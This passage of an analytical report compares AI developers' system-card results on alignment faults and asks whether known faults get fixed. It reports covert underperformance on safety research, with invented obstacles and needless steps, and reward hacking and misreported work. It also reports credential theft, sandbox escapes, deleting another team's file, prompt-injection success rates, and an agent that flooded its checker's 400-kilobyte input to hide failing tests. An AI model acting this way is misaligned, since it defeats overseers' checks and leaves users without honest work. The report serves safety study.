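| Attacked the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Misaligned workplace outcomes, no confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Misaligned workplace outcomes, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

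Flags at severity 3 or above fell by about 53%. Astra also misreported its coding work about a quarter as often as Sol in a test that OpenAI designed to tempt models into dishonesty. But Astra did worse in one category, searching for credentials more often. In one simulated task, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages.

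The fall from 18.8% to 3.4% in the workplace result comes from runs without the confirmation policy, an instruction that tells the model when to stop and ask for approval. With the policy, which users get by default, the rate fell from 8.0% to 3.0%. The written instruction therefore removed more than half of Sol's bad outcomes with no further training.

A developer could produce a table like this by training on the tests. OpenAI could not have done so with the blocked-command and warning tests, because it built them after Astra had finished training. It built the planted-target test after the Hugging Face incident and reported that it had made no training tasks to imitate it. Astra's training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions wherever they arose in other tasks, so the planted target was a fair test of whether the effects of that training carried over.

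OpenAI reported changes throughout Astra's training. It altered the mix of pretraining data and graded the model's attempts more carefully and consistently during RL. It also used a large and varied set of examples to teach Astra the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI described the result as the culmination of several long-running projects but did not separate the effects of the changes.

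A new pretraining mix usually means a new base model, so OpenAI could not have added that part of the remedy to Sol just before the July release. It could have improved the grading, but that would have meant repeating an RL run. The projects were long-running, so some of the work was probably under way while OpenAI prepared Sol, but its documents don't show that it had a finished remedy in July. Astra was also more capable than Sol and overreached less, so more persistence doesn't necessarily lead to more overreach. However, too much changed between the models for the comparison to measure a safety tax.

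The remedy carried over unevenly to smaller models. On 22 September OpenAI added results for GPT-6 Sol, which received 36% fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol but ignored warnings only modestly less often. In another test, OpenAI planted a message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. GPT-6 Sol followed them in 11% of the runs where it found the board, compared with 52% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for Astra.

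### Shifting tests and suspicious models

The 53% fall rests on only 107 flags, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two models had the same true rate, a split as uneven as 73 to 34 would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons. The choice of baseline matters more, because Sol had a higher rate than GPT-5.5 and part of Astra's improvement may only reverse that increase. If Sol's rate was more than about 2.1 times GPT-5.5's, Astra still takes severe actions more often than GPT-5.5 did. Readers can't check this by comparing separate cards, because OpenAI expanded the monitor's categories from 6 to 11 after the GPT-5.6 card and had already warned that severity grades were not directly comparable between cards.

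Small revisions to a test can change the scores too. In September OpenAI reran five of its alignment tests in slightly updated versions. Sol's rate of trying to get round a blocked command rose from 5% to 7.3%, and its rate of attacking the planted target from 55.4% to 59.6%. Shifts of that size would obscure many of the differences developers report between one model and the next. They hardly affect the comparison with Astra, which stayed at zero on both tests.

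A harder problem is that a model may behave better when it suspects a test. In the coding simulation, Astra's written reasoning showed such suspicion in 9.6% of runs, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model expressed suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. But this check misses any suspicion Astra doesn't write down, and Astra is unusually good at controlling what it writes. OpenAI tested this control by giving models rules for their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments), Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%.

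The monitor that assigns severity grades relies on that same written reasoning. Astra's reasoning is shorter and contains less incriminating detail, so the monitor may raise fewer flags for the same conduct. This would explain the whole fall only if the monitor missed more than half of the severe cases it would have caught in Sol, which seems like a lot. However, OpenAI found that monitors were generally less effective on Astra than on Sol, even when they could see both its reasoning and its actions. The planted-target test is safer evidence because it counts what the model did.

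Outside testers disagreed about how much Astra had improved. In Apollo Research's simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment.

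AISI found a change for the worse in simulated hacking tests where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra completed an attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. Clearer instructions made such malicious actions much rarer. By OpenAI's published counts, Astra took them in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how far this influenced it. The result is much less worrying if Astra attacks only what it correctly takes to be fake, but other developers' models have attacked real systems that they wrongly judged to be simulated.

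*GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues against any broad claim about alignment that rests on counting flags in everyday tasks. AISI's result gives this objection some support, since the same model left OpenAI's planted target alone but attacked outsiders in another simulation of similar work. The record supports the narrower claim that Astra fixed Sol's faults in the situations OpenAI tested.

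### Faults that surfaced after Astra's release

On 4 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling the researchers. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how OpenAI measured this. Researchers changed only the names, comments and documentation in identical code, so that the same job looked like either safety research or research on making models more capable. They used a hidden checklist to record how much of the job Astra finished.

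Astra completed about 10% of the items when the job looked like safety research and 16% when it looked like capability research. Sol had shown essentially no gap. Leaving out open refusals reduced Astra's gap from 6 percentage points to 5, and leaving out runs where its reasoning showed a decision to hold back reduced it to 4.7. The gap shrank to 0.75 points only after OpenAI also removed every run with even a brief ethical doubt.

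When OpenAI's staff used Astra in their everyday work, its reasoning showed a decision to silently withhold help in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capability requests. OpenAI, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, cautions that these rates may be lower bounds, because the model can underperform without stating such a decision in its reasoning.

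OpenAI's staff first noticed the behaviour on 20 August, two weeks before Astra's release. OpenAI's launch summary, *Safety overview* (2026), described strategic underperformance only in tests that pushed the model to evade its monitors. But Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, as "very worried" that Astra was sabotaging safety tasks it didn't like. OpenAI therefore knew about the fault at release, although it may not have measured it carefully until later.

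The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during RL. OpenAI found one grader that, in certain tests, scored quiet underperformance higher than refusing or doing the whole job. It also found a fine-tuning dataset that made the model more likely to invent permission limits. When researchers subtracted that dataset's effect from the finished model's weights, the gap disappeared. But this is not a normal training method, and further experiments did not show that the dataset alone was responsible, so the cause remains unsettled.

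OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, and its simplest hypothesis is that the model was too cautious. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, suggested that safety research looks too much like the requests that models learn to refuse. For example, a developer trying to build better monitors might ask a model to train another model to evade monitors. If he is right, the fault is a side effect of safety training. That is also a reason for caution about late alignment stages, because a hurried correction could create a new fault that nobody has time to find.

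OpenAI then dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after internal tests. This decision is some of the best evidence that the company does not always put the schedule first. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe and did not accurately report what it had done. These faults closely resemble those that OpenAI had accepted in Sol. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at not giving up early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within bounds.

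OpenAI held GPT-6.1 back while it was trying to win business customers from Anthropic. Its standards may have risen after the Hugging Face incident. Waiting was also easier than it would have been in July, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and GPT-6.1 would have behaved worse than the model it would have replaced.

GPT-6.2 Astra did reach the public. According to system card passages quoted by thezvi, OpenAI found that it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but showed more signs of recognising tests and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. In that last respect, honesty about finished work had slipped again, after improving from GPT-5.5 to Sol and from Sol to Astra. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 resisted jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's refusals) less well, and adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses. As with Sol, the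 company corrected a weakness to misuse before release and disclosed a weakness in reporting.

### The record on the four questions

The table applies the four questions to each fault. "Several together" means that OpenAI named more than one change without separating their effects.

| Fault | Known at the earlier release? | Comparable later test? | Did the rate fall? | Change named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
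| Deception in chat, o3 to GPT-5 | Unclear | Yes | Yes, 4.8% to 2.1% | Yes, training on impossible tasks |
| Calculator hacking, GPT-5.1 Thinking to GPT-5.6 Sol | Unclear | Yes, by simulation | Yes, to none seen | Cause named, a faulty reward |
| Goblins, GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 | Yes | No figure in the GPT-5.6 card | Unknown | Yes, reward removed and data filtered |
| Misreported work in chat, GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Yes | Yes, by about 30% | No |
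| Severe unrequested actions, GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Yes | No, it rose | Suspected cause, greater persistence |
| Severe unrequested actions, GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Yes, on the same tasks | Yes, by about 53% | Several together |
| Ignored warnings, GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | The general fault, yes | Yes, on a new test | Yes, 64% to 19% | Several together |
| Covert underperformance, GPT-6 Astra | Yes, observed two weeks before | OpenAI was still developing tests in November | Unknown | Suspected causes only |
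| Obstacles left out of reports, GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 | Unclear | Yes | No, it rose | No |

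## Anthropic's system cards, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5.2

OpenAI made so many changes between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra that outsiders can't tell which mattered. Anthropic's system cards contain one case that is easier to interpret. For Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, Anthropic left out a part of the previous model's training that had contributed to dishonesty. A benchmark score fell as a result, and Anthropic published the lower score.

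Anthropic's Opus models are more capable than its Sonnet models, and the line that began with Claude Mythos Preview is more capable than both. Later models in that line come in two versions, Fable and Mythos. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two versions are the same underlying model. Behaviour such as cheating on tasks should therefore be much the same in both.

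### Impossible tasks, from Opus 4 to Opus 4.8

Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4's cheating rate on impossible coding tasks from 5% to 19% when the prompt discouraged cheating, so the Claude 4 models improved less on Claude 3.7 Sonnet than it first appeared. At 5%, customers could have nearly solved the problem with an instruction, leaving little for another training stage to do, but the corrected rate left more to fix.

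Anthropic later added a second kind of impossible task, in which the model operates ordinary software through a graphical interface. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 gives the example of a request to tag a GitHub issue that doesn't exist. An honest model reports the problem and waits for instructions, but one that cheats might create the issue and tag it without telling the user. The web page *Reward Hacking* lists the cheating rates Anthropic reported for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on both kinds of task.

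| Impossible tasks | Prompt | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No anti-hacking prompt | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Anti-hacking prompt | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Graphical interface | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Graphical interface | Anti-hacking prompt | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview cheated less in every row and responded better to the instruction. The instruction made little difference to how often Opus 4.6 cheated in coding, and in the graphical tasks Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the instruction than without it.

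All four coding figures are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that each comes from about 40 attempts. If so, without the anti-hacking prompt Opus 4.6 cheated in only three more attempts than Mythos Preview, and with the prompt it cheated in only seven more. Neither gap would be statistically reliable on its own.

Cheating may also have become more common before Mythos Preview. With an anti-hacking prompt, Opus 4 cheated on 19% of impossible coding tasks and Opus 4.6 on 37.5%. If the test stayed the same, the rate nearly doubled from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview only brought it back to Opus 4's level. But Anthropic may have changed the test, as it often does. For Opus 4.8, it replaced the graders in several other evaluations and warned that older models' scores might shift.

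Opus 4.8 cheated on the graphical tasks less often than any earlier Claude model, whether the prompt encouraged or discouraged overeager behaviour. But its system card has no section on impossible coding tasks, so the series of results on those tasks that began with Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a gap at the release where Anthropic made its most informative change to training.

### The training that Anthropic left out

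Part of Opus 4.7's training focused on business skills and on robustness against other AI agents that try to cheat or exploit the model, both of which are useful for a model that will buy and sell on a customer's behalf. But Anthropic discovered that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8, which followed six weeks after Opus 4.7. The mechanism is plausibly the same one that produced the lookup table in the prime-factor example, since a grader that measures only profit scores a successful bluff as highly as an equally profitable honest bargain.

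The effects showed up in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs. The model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a year. It makes thousands of decisions as it finds suppliers by email, negotiates with them, manages its stock and sets prices. Its score is the money it has at the end.

| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 | −27% |
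| Maximum | $10,937 | $2,992 | −73% |

Andon Labs found no clear instances of the worrying conduct seen in other recent models, but Opus 4.8 fell for scams more easily and got worse deals from other agents. Opus 4.7 had a higher balance at the higher effort setting, while Opus 4.8 had a higher balance at the lower one. This is strange and may just reflect variation between simulated years, so the size of the drop from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 is uncertain, but Opus 4.8 did worse at both settings.

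Not all of the lost money was a safety tax. Some of Opus 4.7's earnings may have come from deceiving its trading partners, and any honest model would have to do without those. Falling for scams, however, is a real loss of ability. To separate these two losses, Anthropic would have needed to train Opus 4.8 both with and without the component, then check how each version made its money.

The remedy removed training, so it needed no extra stage and may have used less compute. Finding the cause was harder, as with OpenAI's goblins, where the company could easily remove the faulty reward once it had found it. The published account doesn't show when Anthropic made the connection. If it did so only after releasing Opus 4.7, it can't have withheld a known remedy from that model.

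### Gains in honesty

Opus 4.8 was also more honest about its own work. In one test, Anthropic gave the model the record of a coding session with failing tests, missing features and unapproved design decisions, then asked it to summarise what it had done. Anthropic didn't ask about problems, and in some versions it congratulated the model on a great job. Opus 4.8 left out the important failures 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls this a fivefold drop, but the figures imply a more than sevenfold drop, so at least one of the numbers is probably wrong. By Anthropic's account, Opus 4.7 was almost as bad as Mythos Preview.

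Three smaller tests pointed the same way:

- When a dataset contained broken measurements and the code silently counted them as zeros, Opus 4.8 never reported the distorted result. It was the first Claude model to manage this. The usual failure was to notice the problem and report the number anyway, and Opus 4.5 had been especially prone to it.
- When a misleading codebase required the model to trace a value through several files, Opus 4.8 always did so. Opus 4.7 cut corners and gave a wrong answer 25% of the time.
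- When users asked for the exact command to run an unfamiliar program, Opus 4.8 was overconfident less than a tenth as often as Opus 4.7.

Anthropic describes these tests as "toy" evaluations, much shorter than the sessions in which such faults are most likely. In the summary test, the model was also reporting on failures it hadn't produced itself. None of the tests involved business negotiations, so removing the component can't explain all of the improvement. Anthropic linked the removal to better conduct in Vending-Bench but did not say how much it contributed to honesty in coding.

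Some of Opus 4.8's honesty came from declining to answer when it was uncertain. This was the main reason it gave wrong answers less often than any of the five other Claude models compared on four tests of factual knowledge. Its score for right answers minus wrong answers was about the same as Opus 4.7's, and admitting uncertainty more often would not have raised its score on a benchmark that counted only right answers.

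The same caution lowered Opus 4.8's score on part of the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. On questions whose answers are stated in an accompanying passage, it was correct 72.1% of the time, down from 81.3% for Opus 4.7. In about 97% of its errors, it said the answer could not be determined. People who tried the model before release also complained that it hesitated too much, stopped early and asked unnecessary questions. It sometimes told them to go to bed. OpenAI had the opposite problem with Sol, which was so persistent that it went beyond its instructions.

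### Weaker resistance to hidden instructions

Opus 4.8 was also easier to hijack through prompt injection in most settings. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material the model reads during a task, such as a web page or an email. For example, an assistant summarising someone's inbox might find a message telling it to forward private correspondence to a stranger. Anthropic measured how often such attacks succeeded with and without added detectors. The results below are attack success rates for models with their reasoning switched on, so lower is better.

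| Setting | Opus 4.7 alone | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.7 with detectors | Opus 4.8 with detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General tool use, within 100 attempts | 6.0% | 9.6% | – | – |
| Coding, one attempt | 2.3% | 7.0% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Coding, within 200 attempts | 60.0% | 57.5% | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| Graphical interface, one attempt | 0.5% | 7.1% | 0.6% | 5.1% |
| Graphical interface, within 200 attempts | 7.1% | 50.0% | 14.3% | 57.1% |
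| Web browser, per attempt | 40.0% | 31.5% | 4.2% | 0.5% |

Resistance fell most in the graphical interface test, though it had only 14 cases. Attackers who could keep trying succeeded in one case against Opus 4.7 and in seven against Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 did better in the browser test, but that comparison favoured it because professional attackers had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then tried the same attacks on the other models. A fairer comparison came from a week-long contest in which expert attackers competed for prizes without knowing which model they were facing. In that contest, Opus 4.8 was less resistant than Opus 4.7 but more resistant than Sonnet 4.6.

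With the detectors on, Opus 4.8 was still easier to hijack than the other model in coding and in the graphical interface. Anthropic acknowledges a slight regression in coding. It says in its summary that its safeguards close the gap between the two models in practice, but the table supports that only for browsers.

The removed training may have contributed to Opus 4.8's weaker resistance to prompt injection, since it covered adversarial agents and a scammer's email has a lot in common with a hidden instruction, but the evidence doesn't establish this. Anthropic links the removal to scams in Vending-Bench, but describes a different trade-off when it discusses prompt injection. Opus 4.8 is less likely to mistake harmless text for an attack and interrupt legitimate work, and Anthropic considers this a better balance overall.

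### Giving up points to remove a fault

According to the benchmark explanation, faults that earn points should survive until the scoring changes. Opus 4.7's business training seems to have helped it earn money in Vending-Bench, but Anthropic removed the training even though the scoring stayed the same. That counts against the strong claim that developers never give up a benchmark score to fix a fault.

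Anthropic gave up little, though. Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.7 on nearly every other capability test that Anthropic reported. Its score rose from 9.9% to 15.5% on AutomationBench, where a model carries out office workflows across dozens of programs, and from 79.1% to 82.2% on MCP Atlas, which tests the use of software tools. Anthropic could therefore still present the new model as a clear improvement. Customers are also unlikely to choose a coding assistant based on how well it runs a simulated vending business. The case would be much stronger evidence if the removal had lowered Opus 4.8's score on a leading coding benchmark by several points and put it behind Opus 4.7.

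Anthropic chose to release a model that was worse at business over one that was less honest, but it does not treat the loss as permanent. It is working on training that would restore the model's business ability without the dishonesty. If that succeeds, delaying Opus 4.8 until the new training was ready might have avoided the lower score, so the release schedule may have affected which fault remained.

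### A growing interest in the grader

Anthropic knowingly released Opus 4.8 with another fault closely connected to over-optimization. During training, the model increasingly reasoned about how a grader would score its work. Anthropic had Opus 4.7 summarise several hundred thousand of the new model's training attempts, and in roughly 0.1% of them Opus 4.8 speculated about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. It sometimes chose an answer by guessing what a hidden test would catch, or submitted one that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong. Like earlier models, it also recovered reference solutions from places such as a project's version history. Anthropic had trained the Claude 4 models in environments with fewer loopholes a year earlier, but some evidently remained.

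In one example, an early version of the model was adding a post to a business's social media scheduler for a user who wanted the hashtags kept out of the post itself. Nobody had mentioned a grader, but the model listed four things that a grader would probably check. It then made a minor decision, whether to add a signature, based on that list rather than on what the user wanted.

A more serious case came from work inside Anthropic. A second language model was checking whether Opus 4.8 had finished a coding task, and sent it back to work whenever the session showed failing tests. Opus 4.8 decided the checker was wrong. It opened the script behind the checker's messages and found that the checker received only the last 400 kilobytes of the session. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and printed a large volume of successful results to push the old failures out of the checker's input.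 Anthropic saw very few attempts of this kind.

Anthropic called the speculation about graders the most concerning trend in the model's training, because it may mean the model puts looking successful ahead of succeeding. It found no accompanying rise in bad behaviour. But Anthropic also had Mythos Preview check a draft of the findings against the company's internal discussions, and that review noted that no test was specifically for gaming of the training process. Anthropic agreed that better measurements would be desirable.

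METR's warning about penalising detected cheating also applies to the obvious remedy here, which is to penalise the model for writing about graders. Anthropic had already found signs of unwritten reasoning about graders in a small share of training attempts. Closing the loopholes in the training tasks would be slower. The lack of a quick and reliable fix is therefore a credible reason for not adding a stage to address this fault. Anthropic also judged the fault tolerable because it expected no significant new problems in use.

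### System prompts in place of training

Anthropic addressed some faults in ordinary conversation much more quickly, by changing the system prompt. Opus 4.8 was worse than its predecessor in several ways at talking with people in distress. It more often recommended a disputed technique for people who self-harm and gave inaccurate assurances about the confidentiality of crisis lines. It also speculated about the causes of people's distress and more often presented itself as always available. Before the release, Anthropic added or strengthened instructions on these points in the system prompt for claude.ai, its chat service, and each problem became less common there. It left further work on the model itself to future training.

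The claude.ai prompt covers only part of the model's use, because developers who build on Claude through Anthropic's API write their own system prompts. Anthropic only encourages them to add similar safeguards. In long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Opus 4.8 responded appropriately 58% of the time without a system prompt and 78% of the time with the claude.ai prompt, with uncertainties of about 14 and 12 points respectively. Opus 4.7 scored 44% and 72%, so the specific regressions appeared in a model whose overall score had, if anything, improved.

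Anthropic also strengthened the claude.ai prompt to shorten the model's long-winded refusals. For conversations about eating disorders, it again used the prompt and left the remaining gap to future training. In child-safety tests without the prompt, the model sometimes recognised a risk but gave way when the user offered an innocent explanation. The prompt largely resolved this on claude.ai, and Anthropic listed the underlying weakness as an area for continued work. Anthropic did the same with its next major models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, handling some issues through the claude.ai prompt and leaving the training fixes to later releases.

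These are the clearest cases in Anthropic's system cards of the company finding a fault before launch and postponing the repair to the model. They fit the release-schedule explanation, because changing a prompt takes hours and retraining takes much longer. But they also fit the view that the remaining fault was tolerable. Anthropic regarded the prompt changes as its most effective remedy because individuals mostly use Claude through claude.ai. In the release inequality, a patch reduces the harm that extra training could still prevent, but not the cost of that training. A fairly good patch can therefore make retraining seem not worth the cost, even though the patch doesn't help customers outside claude.ai.

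### The record up to Opus 4.8

The table applies the four questions to the main faults. "Unclear" under the last question means the published results do not show what caused the change.

| Fault | Known at the earlier release? | Comparable later test? | Did the rate fall? | Change named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special-casing of tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Several together |
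| Impossible coding tasks with an anti-hacking prompt, Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 | Yes, but first reported too low | Uncertain, the test may have changed | No, 19% to 37.5% | Unclear |
| Impossible coding tasks with an anti-hacking prompt, Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | The general fault, yes | Yes | Yes, 37.5% to 20.0%, on few attempts | Unclear |
| Impossible graphical tasks, neutral prompt, Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | No, the test came later | Yes | Yes, 24.0% to 13.3% | Unclear |
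| Impossible graphical tasks, Mythos Preview to Opus 4.8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Misconduct in Vending-Bench 2, Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 | Unclear | Yes | Yes, to no clear cases | Yes, training component removed |
| Failures left out of coding summaries, Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 | Unclear | Yes | Yes, to 3.7% | Unclear |
| Prompt injection in graphical interfaces, Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 | Yes | Yes, with the same attacker | No, 0.5% to 7.1% for one attempt | Unclear |
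| Speculation about graders, Opus 4.8 | Yes | Unclear | Unknown | Unclear |

### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed within a month of Opus 4.8. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as very low and found that Mythos 5 behaved roughly like Opus 4.8. In July, the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the risk rating from "very low" to "low" and described rare cases in which the model worked around restrictions during internal use.

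A harsher test shows how much those general assessments could miss. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to confine a program. In most of the more than 1,800 scenarios, a model could solve the task only by escaping, so it had to either fail or break the rules, as in an impossible-task test. Anthropic recorded how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

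| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 broke out in fewer than 60 scenarios (3.1%), compared with roughly 700 (39%) for Mythos 5, a difference too large to be due to chance. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also had low rates, which suggests that Anthropic changed something in the training that these models share. The published figures don't identify that change, and it is unclear whether Anthropic had measured the 39% rate before it released Mythos 5. The drop is good evidence that a remedy existed by November, but it does little to show that Anthropic withheld one in June.

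In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remained low. But thezvi noticed that Mythos 5.2's scores on some tests of harmful requests had fallen, and found it odd that Anthropic had allowed this. Most of the scores were still very high, and thezvi suspected that the model was often right when the grading rubric marked it wrong.

A larger doubt about the sandbox result is that Mythos 5.2 may have behaved well because it suspected a test. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic also looked for signs of suspicion in the models' internal workings during a broad set of simulated conversations and tasks. A transcript scored high if the model privately treated the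 situation as a test and this affected a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the 5.2 card because Anthropic hardly estimates whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Anthropic had gone somewhat further with Opus 4.8. It suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and found modest changes in behaviour.

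In the figures cheema quotes, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 showed almost the same awareness of being tested (36% and 35%), yet Mythos 5.1 broke out of the sandbox more than six times as often. Something other than awareness must therefore explain most of the difference between them, unless the sandbox made Opus 5.5 far more suspicious than the other scenarios did. Mythos 5.2 is harder to interpret because its awareness also rose. Repeating the sandbox test with that awareness suppressed would show how much of the 3.1% depends on the model suspecting that nothing real is at stake.

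## Independent tests and the disclosures of other developers

OpenAI and Anthropic designed, ran and graded most of the tests in their system cards, largely on their own models, so those tests provide little basis for comparing either company with its rivals. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, a security company founded by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, published cheating rates for 20 models from several developers on the same set of tasks. The rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%.

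### How Gray Swan tests for cheating

One of the 17 benchmarks in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests for reward hacking, using 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the tasks private so that they stay out of training data.

Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent counts as cheating if it interferes with the scoring, meets a goal by defeating its purpose, or does something off limits. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a storage cache shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

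| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
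| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

(Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it. Those tested included models from Nvidia and from the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot.)

The order of the top models is less certain than their scores suggest. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for the whole difference between Astra and the two Claude models. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and the scores of Astra and Gemini 4 Neon fall just outside it, on opposite sides. The bottom of the table is much more certain, because Gemini 3.8 Flash's score of 62.8% is equivalent to cheating in every run of nearly 16 scenarios.

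Gray Swan's report, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, sets a target cheating rate "very close to 0%" because agents get chances to cheat many times a day. An agent with 100 such chances in a week would cheat on about four of them at Opus 5.5's rate and 63 at Gemini 3.8 Flash's.

Gray Swan also sells private tests to the companies it ranks. It pays for the public tests itself, keeps editorial control and has a written policy on conflicts of interest (Gray Swan, 2026). Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, which is uncomfortable because OpenAI took the first four places. But Google and xAI are customers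 too, and their models came last. Gray Swan also developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia, whose open-weight model had some of the worst results on both cheating and resistance to hidden instructions. Any bias from these commercial ties isn't obvious in the results.

### Competitors with very different rates

Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September 2026, one day before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* (Doshi and Popa, 2026) presents the model as suited to agentic workflows, in which a model works through many steps using tools. Gray Swan tests this kind of work, and its announcement lists GPT-6 Astra among five models with rates between 0.7% and 9.5%. Google and OpenAI faced the same rivals that week and sell to many of the same programmers, so pressure that affects both equally can't explain a gap of more than 50 points between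 their models.

The pressure may not be equal across developers, though. Race models and the laboratory game predict that competitors who are behind take more risks. The ranking loosely fits this, since OpenAI and Anthropic sell the most capable agents and have the lowest rates. Capability could also explain the pattern, because a more capable agent can finish more tasks honestly and has less need of a shortcut. And OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July with faults it already knew about, even though it was ahead.

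Spending on alignment is the most obvious alternative, and the hardest to check because developers don't publish comparable budgets. The tracker does show that a developer's cheating rate can fall quickly. Opus 5, released in July, cheated in 14.1% of runs, and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. This agrees with Anthropic's own sandbox test, where its autumn models broke out far less often than Mythos 5 had. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, and the Gemini 4 models in between 8.0% and 19.5%. Gemini 4 Neon came only eleven weeks after Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both companies still faced competition while their rates fell.

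Size and price don't fully explain Flash's high cheating rate. Flash is Google's cheaper line, and a developer might reasonably put less work into correcting a cheaper model, so price may be part of the reason. But GPT-6.2 Sol is also the cheaper companion to a flagship, and it cheated in only 1.1% of runs.

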